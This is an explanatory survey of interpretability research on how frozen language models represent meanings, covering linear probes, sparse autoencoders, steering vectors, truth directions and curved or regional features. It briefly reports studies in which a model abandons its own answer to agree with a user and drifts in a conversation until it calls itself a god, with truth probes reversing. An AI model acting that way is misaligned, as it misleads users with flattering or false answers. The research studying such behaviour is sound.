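# Global and local structure of meaning representations in frozen language models

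## What does it mean for a language model to represent a meaning?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for every word, and some patterns in those numbers track what the text is about. One combination might be high when a film review is favourable and low when it is hostile. Researchers call such a property a feature, and they say the model represents it when they can detect it in the numbers. The term is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and settles on one only provisionally. For most purposes, a feature can be taken to mean any property of the text that the model represents internally.

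Much of the research assumes that each feature corresponds to a single direction in the space of these numbers. Some newer work argues instead that the direction can change with the context.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which draws on the current token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The layer adds the output of both parts to the vector that came in:

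vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from the total and adds its result back in. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for each possible next token.

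An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304. Attention brings in information from the earlier text, so the token "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights stay unchanged while researchers study it. Its activations still vary with the input, but the model computes them by the same rule each time.

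### Directions and angles

A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The same arithmetic applies to a vector with 2,304 entries, which is an arrow in a space with 2,304 axes.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths. Both vectors here have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction. The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a value of 1.

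Researchers often measure how much of a feature an activation contains by taking the activation's dot product with a fixed vector, called a linear probe. If the probe is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, the activation (3, 4) scores 4.8 and (−3, 4) scores 0.

The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore study directions and the angles between them, which this rotation preserves.

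### Finding axes and matching them

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the main axes of a cloud of points. It subtracts the average, finds the direction along which the points spread most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already found. If the cloud is shaped like a pancake, two axes describe it well even in a space of thousands of dimensions. PCA ranks directions by spread alone, so a leading axis may reflect punctuation or word position as easily as meaning.

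Two PCA fits to similar data can return axes that differ by a rotation. Comparing coordinates from the two fits then requires undoing that rotation with an orthogonal matrix, a square table of numbers that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Multiplying an orthogonal matrix Q by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

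The Procrustes problem asks which orthogonal matrix best carries one set of points onto another, when it is known which point goes with which. Put the first set into the columns of a matrix A and the second into the columns of B. The task is to choose Q so that the sum of squared distances between the columns of QA and those of B is as small as possible. The solution has three steps:

1. Compute the matrix BAᵀ, where ᵀ marks the transpose.
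2. Factor it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches along the axes.
3. Discard the stretching and keep Q = UVᵀ.

For example, if the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) are paired with (0, 1) and (−2, 0), the method returns a quarter turn anticlockwise, which matches them exactly. With real activations, some distance nearly always remains after alignment, and its size shows how much the two sets differ beyond orientation. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) uses the same factorisation to relate PCA axes fitted to different groups of activations in one layer.

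### The linear representation hypothesis

Modern interest in directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" seemed to act as a gender direction. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the inside of neural networks: features correspond to directions in activation space. In the formulation of Elhage and colleagues, an activation is a weighted sum,

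x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each z is the amount of that feature present. The amounts can depend on the text in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from amounts to activation, is linear.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that this formula leaves open whether a linear probe can recover the amounts. They therefore distinguish a feature's representation vector, which enters the sum, from its probe vector, which measures the amount. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Both probes recover the amount of their own feature exactly, although neither equals that feature's representation vector. When two studies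 report different directions for one concept, one may have measured the representation vector and the other the probe vector.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, several models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can describe. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a nonlinear feature is not one of the linear ones.

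Results also depend on the feature and the test data. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. That seems right, so a claim that a feature is linear should also name the other three.

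### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A model that predicts text well presumably needs many more than n features. Superposition is the proposal that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. This interference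 does little harm when few features occur at once.

Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed for linear probes to recover m features grows only with the logarithm of m, so a space can store a number of features exponential in its number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed also depends on how many features can be active together. If at most k are, it grows roughly with k squared for linear probes, whereas non-linear methods need only about k dimensions, again times a logarithm. The theorem shows that there is room for superposition in principle, but not that any trained language model represents features this way.

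### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

If superposition occurs, the feature directions outnumber the dimensions and nobody has a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to learn such a list from the activations of a frozen model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of amounts z, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and the columns of D are the learned directions, together called a dictionary. Training minimises

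‖x − (b + Dz)‖² + λ · (a penalty on the amounts in z)

where the number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against accuracy. One public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, uses, has about 16,000 dictionary entries for 2,304 dimensions, with about 82 entries active on an average token.

Many dictionary entries have a clear theme when people inspect the texts that activate them, but the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few entries and has no term for meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats it as a separate question whether the model's own computation uses a feature that an SAE finds.

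A linear probe can likewise detect information that has no influence on what the model writes next. To test for influence, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. They usually do this with a steering vector, a direction that they scale and add to activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. One common method, described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), is to collect activations for contrasting texts, such as truthful and deceptive ones, and subtract one average from the other. If adding the resulting vector makes the model's answers more truthful, the direction has a causal effect.

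Even then, some doubt remains about what the experiment has found. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an intervention that changed a model's answer through a normally dormant pathway. The intervention combined two components. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The result therefore did not show how the unedited model reached its answers.

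### Global and local accounts

Researchers who use probes, SAE entries or steering vectors usually assume a global account, in which one vector represents a feature wherever it occurs in a layer. Activations still vary with context, but this account attributes the variation to the amounts z and keeps the directions w the same for every token.

In a local account, the directions can also vary across activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides this space into regions and describes each activation by the centre of its region plus an offset along a few axes specific to that region. A feature such as sentiment could then have one direction in activations from film reviews and another in activations from computer code.

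Under the global account, two occurrences involve the same feature if they involve the same vector. A local account allows the vectors to differ, so it needs another rule. Otherwise, anyone could group unrelated directions and call them a single feature. Street maps have a similar problem when neighbouring sheets have different orientations. A road may run up one sheet and leftwards across the next, and a traveller can tell it is the same road only by using the strip that both sheets cover to align them. For activations, the overlap is the data that two regions share, and a Procrustes fit can estimate the rotation between the regions. *Semantic Sections* (Javidnia, 2026) uses this idea to define a feature as a family of local directions that the fitted transformations carry into one another.

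If the global account is right, directions estimated for the same feature in different contexts should have high cosine similarity. Low similarity is evidence against the account, but only weak evidence when the estimates rest on few examples, because noise alone will lower the similarity between two estimates of the same direction.

### Three senses of "shared"

Claims that two models have the same structure can mean quite different things.

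The weakest claim is that the same kinds of object occur in both models. Both might place the days of the week on a circle, or both might contain features whose directions change from region to region. We can establish this by counting and classifying the objects in each model separately. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem of this general type: under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities to text or in none of them. Separately trained models never agree that exactly, so researchers still have to measure whether they share these properties.

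A stronger claim, about neighbourhoods, is that the same items lie near one another in both models, so that if "violin" is close to "cello" in one, it is close to "cello" in the other. Activations from models of different widths have no common axes, and a cosine between them is undefined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that researchers get around this by feeding both models the same inputs and comparing lists of nearest neighbours, or tables of similarities, computed inside each model. Models that agree on one collection of inputs may still disagree on another.

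The most specific claim is that a particular feature in one model corresponds to a particular feature in another. This requires a map between the two models' spaces. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) fits such a map on paired activations, then uses one model's activations to steer another. Similar neighbourhoods do not guarantee that individual features match, since two models can share broad groupings and still differ on a fine distinction. A good fit can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues note that when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are sample inputs, a comparison that allows any invertible linear map generally cannot distinguish two models. A matched feature is therefore convincing only if the map also works on inputs that were not used to fit it.

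## Does one direction keep its meaning in every context?

Researchers test the global account by finding a direction in one set of texts and checking whether it works on a different kind of text. Many directions work in some new contexts but fail in others, and the failures have more than one possible cause.

### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. It starts from pairs of texts that differ in the feature. For each pair, one subtracts the activation for the text without the feature (a⁻) from the activation for the text with it (a⁺), then averages over all N pairs:

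v = (1/N) · Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Suppose two favourable film reviews have the activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two hostile ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (6, 2) and (2, 2), and their difference is v = (4, 0). Using v elsewhere assumes that going from hostile to favourable shifts activations by the same vector in every kind of text. If the shift in comments on computer code is (0, 4), it is at right angles to v, so v can't distinguish favourable comments from hostile ones there. Pooling the two kinds of text equally gives (2, 2), which matches each shift only moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the shift in code comments were (−4, 0), the pooled vector would be zero.

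A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the common logistic form, which turns an activation a into a probability that the feature is present:

p = σ(w · (a − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here μ is the average training activation and w is the direction. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels. The method assumes that the same w separates the two classes in other contexts.

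Probes and differences of means can give different directions even on the same data. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the logistic probe, divides the difference of means by the variance of activations within each class. If the difference is (2, 2) and the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the result is (0.02, 2). The first axis gets little weight because activations vary widely along it for reasons unrelated to the class.

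Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that linear discriminant analysis fully separated classes that overlapped along the difference of means, and that a logistic probe left only minimal overlap. But this separation was measured on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the probes. The model has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a probe to separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points, so the probes would need to be accurate on new texts to show that they had found a real difference between the classes.

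The third method uses a single dictionary entry of a sparse autoencoder, which is one column of D in the reconstruction b + Dz. Training uses no labels, so researchers must search afterwards for an entry whose coefficient in z tracks the feature. They then assume that the entry tracks the same feature in other texts and that the dictionary suits those texts, which it may not. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that adding typing errors to GPT-2's input activates entries unrelated to the content.

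 On such unusual inputs the SAE also tends to rebuild activations less accurately, according to the same 2026 paper.

### Truth across topics and wordings

The easiest test for a direction is on vectors that do not depend on context. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the vectors that Gemma 3 models look up for each token before any layer has run. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they computed a direction by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. Even here the directions were not independent. Shifting a word's vector along one direction changed the model's judgements on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions.

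Truth is the most studied feature inside the layers, and early results on it conflicted. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over between topics and sentence structures, but Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that existing probes failed on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues have since shown that the outcome depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, they trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means every false sentence scores higher than every true one.

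In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost perfectly on plain sentences and close to 0 on negated ones. A probe that only detected whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of domains on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROC around 0.55. In the first, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the second, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the request and counts as the lie. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on the second test and a probe for honesty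 near 1, so these probes didn't cleanly track either. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

Adding an instruction to the prompt can also change a probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before factual sentences, a probe trained on the new prompts was almost at right angles to one trained on the sentences alone. Probes trained with different wordings of the instruction were closely aligned, which suggests that the presence of a question mattered more than its phrasing. In some layers, the original probes were much less accurate on the new prompts, though arithmetic probes lost less accuracy than factual ones.

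Right angles alone do not prove that two probes measure different things. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but they give nearly identical scores, because activations hardly move along the axis on which the probes disagree. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each axis by the variance of the test data:

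weighted cosine = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances. In the example this gives 0.998. Across their datasets the weighted version accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Studies that report only ordinary cosines may therefore overstate how much directions change.

SAE entries are no more dependable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 for SAE entries that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the reading-comprehension questions used for the search, the best entries reached about 80% accuracy and linear probes about 90%. Several entries also worked on equations with missing variables but did badly on another set of yes-or-no questions. The probes did badly on questions about celebrities. For some of the datasets where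 the chosen entries failed, the dictionary contained good entries that the search on the original questions had not picked.

### What happens during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues tracked a direction across successive turns in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a "factuality" probe on Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, using yes-or-no questions paired with both the right and the wrong answer. For each question they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, then summed the differences. A positive total means that the probe still scores right answers higher overall.

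The researchers first told the model that today is opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The total turned negative. The probe might have been tracking whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples labelled by whether they were actually true. They then replayed two existing conversations to the model, one about its consciousness and one in which it talks about chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

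The reversal also occurred when Gemma had produced the replies itself. In a staged argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The change was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal in the opposite-day test, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, which made it unsuitable for the longer test.

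The direction may have kept its meaning, since the model's answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. Perhaps the direction consistently tracks what the current character would assert, which happens to match the truth when there is no conversation. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play reading of this kind. If this reading is right, "factuality" is the wrong label for the direction. A lie detector built on the probe would fail whether the direction changed its meaning or was mislabelled from the start.

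Their steering test is harder to explain with a relabelling. They took a different direction, measured just before the answer. Adding it pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty conversation and towards "no" after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation it still pushed the model towards "yes", so the evidence for a reversal comes from one conversation.

### Steering with one fixed vector

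More ordinary changes of input also affect steering. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors in Llama 2 7B (2023) worked for some behaviours and backfired for others. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on 36 sets of questions about behaviour, using seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven worked on average, but steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. Steering worked better where the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻ pointed the same way.

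*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026) approaches this problem by comparing paraphrases. The reliability of steering also varies between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them.

Some of these failures may reflect a poor choice of layer or strength. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful single direction often exists but takes effort to find, because the best layer and strength differ by concept. They searched over both for 20 concepts, such as humour and flattery, in three models of up to 70 billion parameters. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the differences agreed best cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2 for getting within 5% of the best result, with almost no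 loss of quality. However, for concepts whose direction varied most between questions, even the best fixed vector did worse than asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

### Three explanations of failure

A direction may fail in a new context because researchers estimated it badly, but in these studies a shortage of examples was not usually the cause. Braun found that for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Vectors from different prompt types had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, which is too low for sampling noise to explain.

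Systematic error can arise because some prompt types record the activation at the answer and others just before it, so each vector mixes the behaviour with whatever the model computes at that position. Adding more pairs of the same type will reproduce the same mixture. More varied training texts can help, as they did for the jointly trained truth probe.

The feature may instead need several dimensions. A probe trained in one context would then find only the part that varies there. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers, the two are about equal at layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, and the other, general direction dominates in later layers. The two-dimensional account therefore fits one stage of the model's processing better than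 it fits the model as a whole.

Ying and colleagues found more than two truth dimensions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process on what remained. The first five directions were at right angles to each other, and each classified truth well in every domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked in one domain but were close to guessing elsewhere. A probe trained on one domain probably combines shared and domain-specific directions. Features can also be curved or otherwise nonlinear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the difference of means fails for concepts represented only in this way. Shafran and colleagues handle these cases with regions that each have several axes.

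Finally, the direction may really differ by context. Robertson and colleagues tested this by combining five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per concept. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. If every vector were one common direction plus independent noise, the question would still account for about 20%, because an average over five instructions is itself noisy. The observed share is about twice that, so the direction does seem to vary with the question.

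The size of the effect is less clear. The same researchers divided the average cosine similarity between vectors that share a question by the average over all vectors. A ratio well above 1 means that directions are similar within a question but differ between questions. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest ratio was 1.18, and ten of the 20 concepts fell below 1. However, higher ratios were associated with worse steering across the three models, with a correlation of −0.46. These results fit a moderate change in direction for some concepts better than a separate direction for every question.

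### An experiment to tell them apart

All three explanations predict that a direction found in one context can fail in another. They differ in what would repair it. Suppose researchers have labelled examples of a feature from many contexts and set one context aside. They could then make four comparisons, always scoring on examples not used for fitting:

| If the cause is… | Two samples from one context | One direction fitted on many contexts | A few fixed axes fitted on many contexts | A new direction fitted in the held-out context |
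|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Disagree | Works | Works | Works |
| Systematic error in the training texts | Agree | Works | Works | Works |
| Several dimensions | Agree | Fails | Works | Works |
| A direction that differs by context | Agree | Fails | Fails | Works |

For the fixed axes, the researchers would use a few labelled examples from the held-out context to set each axis's weight, but they could not add new axes. This restriction distinguishes the last two rows. Any finite set of directions fits inside some space of several dimensions, so unrelated directions from ten contexts would look like one ten-dimensional feature until the researchers tested an eleventh context. If even a new direction fails in a context, the feature may have no linear form there.

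Ying and colleagues trained a joint truth probe on all of their domains, and its single direction worked in each of them. This is good evidence that each domain doesn't need its own direction, but weaker evidence about a new domain. Poulis and colleagues found a case where a new direction helped. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that require counting over five cities, while a probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82. They did not test whether a few shared axes would have closed the gap.

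Results from steering methods that adapt to the input are not enough to show whether a direction keeps its meaning in every context. *IDEEA* (2026) groups activations into clusters and steers each input with the direction of its nearest cluster. If this works better than one fixed vector, the reason could be that the right direction differs by context, but it could also be that the feature is fixed and has several dimensions, and switching between directions uses more than one of them. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares its input-dependent changes with the difference of means, and notes that a low cosine similarity between them does not rule out that some other fixed direction would fit.

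The answer may also depend on whether the aim is to detect a feature or to control it. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along their truth directions and measured how much this changed the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain increased this preference slightly, by 0.05 on average on a logarithmic scale, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small and the questions cover only factual knowledge, but the results suggest running the four comparisons twice, scored once by probe accuracy and once by the effect of steering.

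## How are meanings found when they fill a region or a curve?

A single direction suits a feature that varies in amount, but the days of the week form a cycle. Placing them in order along a line puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though one comes just before the other. A circle keeps all neighbouring days together and requires two dimensions.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features of this kind without deciding in advance what they would be. They first had to exclude combinations of simpler features. By their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because,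 however the axes are rotated, a point's position along one axis limits its position along the other.

The researchers grouped SAE dictionary entries that had similar directions, rebuilt activations from each group alone, and looked for results that were hard to split into simpler parts. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B (2023). They could not say why so few other groups had a clear interpretation.

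They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months using ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month. The circle therefore seems to identify the starting month, while a separate mechanism does the arithmetic.

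The circle may simply come from patterns in the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces such shapes in word embedding models, so a circle alone is not evidence that a model calculates with it.

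### Between the days

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports a similar view, reporting that distances along a fitted curve match differences in the model's output.

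Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) challenged this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved activations round the weekday circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, a much earlier layer than in the previous steering experiment. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Stating a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

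They also asked the model to predict the hour of an event. Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents time of day mainly in another direction, and the gaps between days have no known meaning. Continuous features, such as colour, may behave differently.

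In the same study, Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text moved all seven activations together but largely preserved their arrangement and orientation. Two fixed axes therefore seem to describe weekdays well in many contexts even though the activations move, which suggests that a feature can be curved without being local.

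### Curves in a sparse autoencoder

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curve. A small group of dictionary entries can span the space that contains the curve, with the same entries active everywhere on it. Alternatively, each entry can cover a short stretch of the curve. The SAEs in the study mixed the two, often with several redundant entries for the same stretch.

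This helps explain why steering with one entry often works badly, because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. It also means there can be more dictionary entries than features. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by grouping entries according to which tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Similar directions alone were not always enough to identify a group.

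### Dividing the space into regions

Shafran and colleagues start with regions instead of a dictionary of directions. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), treats the activations of a layer as many overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a centre and a few axes along which it is stretched. The probability density at an activation x is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here πₖ is the share of activations in region k, μₖ is the region's centre, and the columns of Wₖ are its axes. N is the Gaussian (bell-shaped) density, and its second argument, the covariance, gives the shape of the cloud. The term WₖWₖᵀ has low rank, so it stretches the cloud in only a few directions. Ψ allows for a little independent noise in each entry of the activation.

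To split an activation, the method first calculates each region's responsibility, which is the probability that the activation came from that region:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ), where Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

It then estimates the position along the region's axes:

zₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

If one region has nearly all the responsibility, the rebuilt activation is μₖ + Wₖzₖ, the region's centre plus an offset. Otherwise it is an average over regions, weighted by responsibility.

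Suppose two regions in two dimensions are equally common, with noise of variance 1 in each entry. Region A has its centre at (10, 0) and one axis, (0, 2). Region B has its centre at (0, 10) and one axis, (2, 0). For the activation (10, 5), region A has a responsibility of almost exactly 1. The position along its axis is 2 × 5 / (1 + 4) = 2, so the offset is (0, 4) and the rebuilt activation is (10, 4). The method treats the remaining (0, 1) as noise.

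Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten axes per region, to two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Llama 3.1 8B. They placed the initial centres with k-means, a standard clustering method, then used gradient descent to raise the probability the mixtures assigned to 100 million unlabelled activations from general text.

Some regions were broad and others narrow. One region in Llama covered film and book genres, with axes for fantasy, television and detective stories. Another covered the word "National", with axes for historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. Gemma's regions were more often tied to particular words, and Llama's to topics. As judged by a language model, 61% of regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% with all three. A broad concept such as emotion can therefore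 spread over several regions.

### Do regions work better than directions?

The localisation test measures whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a given property. Researchers replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. The four tasks concern a city's continent, its language, its country, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from the task.

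| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
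| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, but Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples, which may have given MFA an advantage over SAEs trained on general text.

The controls also complicate the case for regions. A single factor analyzer, with one set of axes for the whole space, did as well as the mixture on the three city tasks. On multiple choice it scored about 35%, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder tasks need local axes. But this control had no more axes than a single region of the mixture. PCA also uses one set of axes for the whole space, and it came close to the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The control may therefore have scored low more because it had too few axes than because it lacked regions.

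For steering, the researchers moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre:

new x = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

A language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched a description of the region. On Gemma, the regions' median combined score was roughly double the SAEs'. On Llama it was about a third higher on average, with weaker results at layer 8. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. The experiment compared randomly chosen regions with randomly chosen SAE entries, so the two methods were tested on different concepts. It also used only the regions' centres, so it gives little evidence about whether the local axes are useful for control.

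An MFA describes only the kinds of activation in its training data. It still assigns an unusual activation to some region, even if none fits well.

### Comparing possible shapes

MFA finds regions without using labels, but it does not identify the overall shape of a feature that spans several of them. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which compares shapes that researchers propose in advance.

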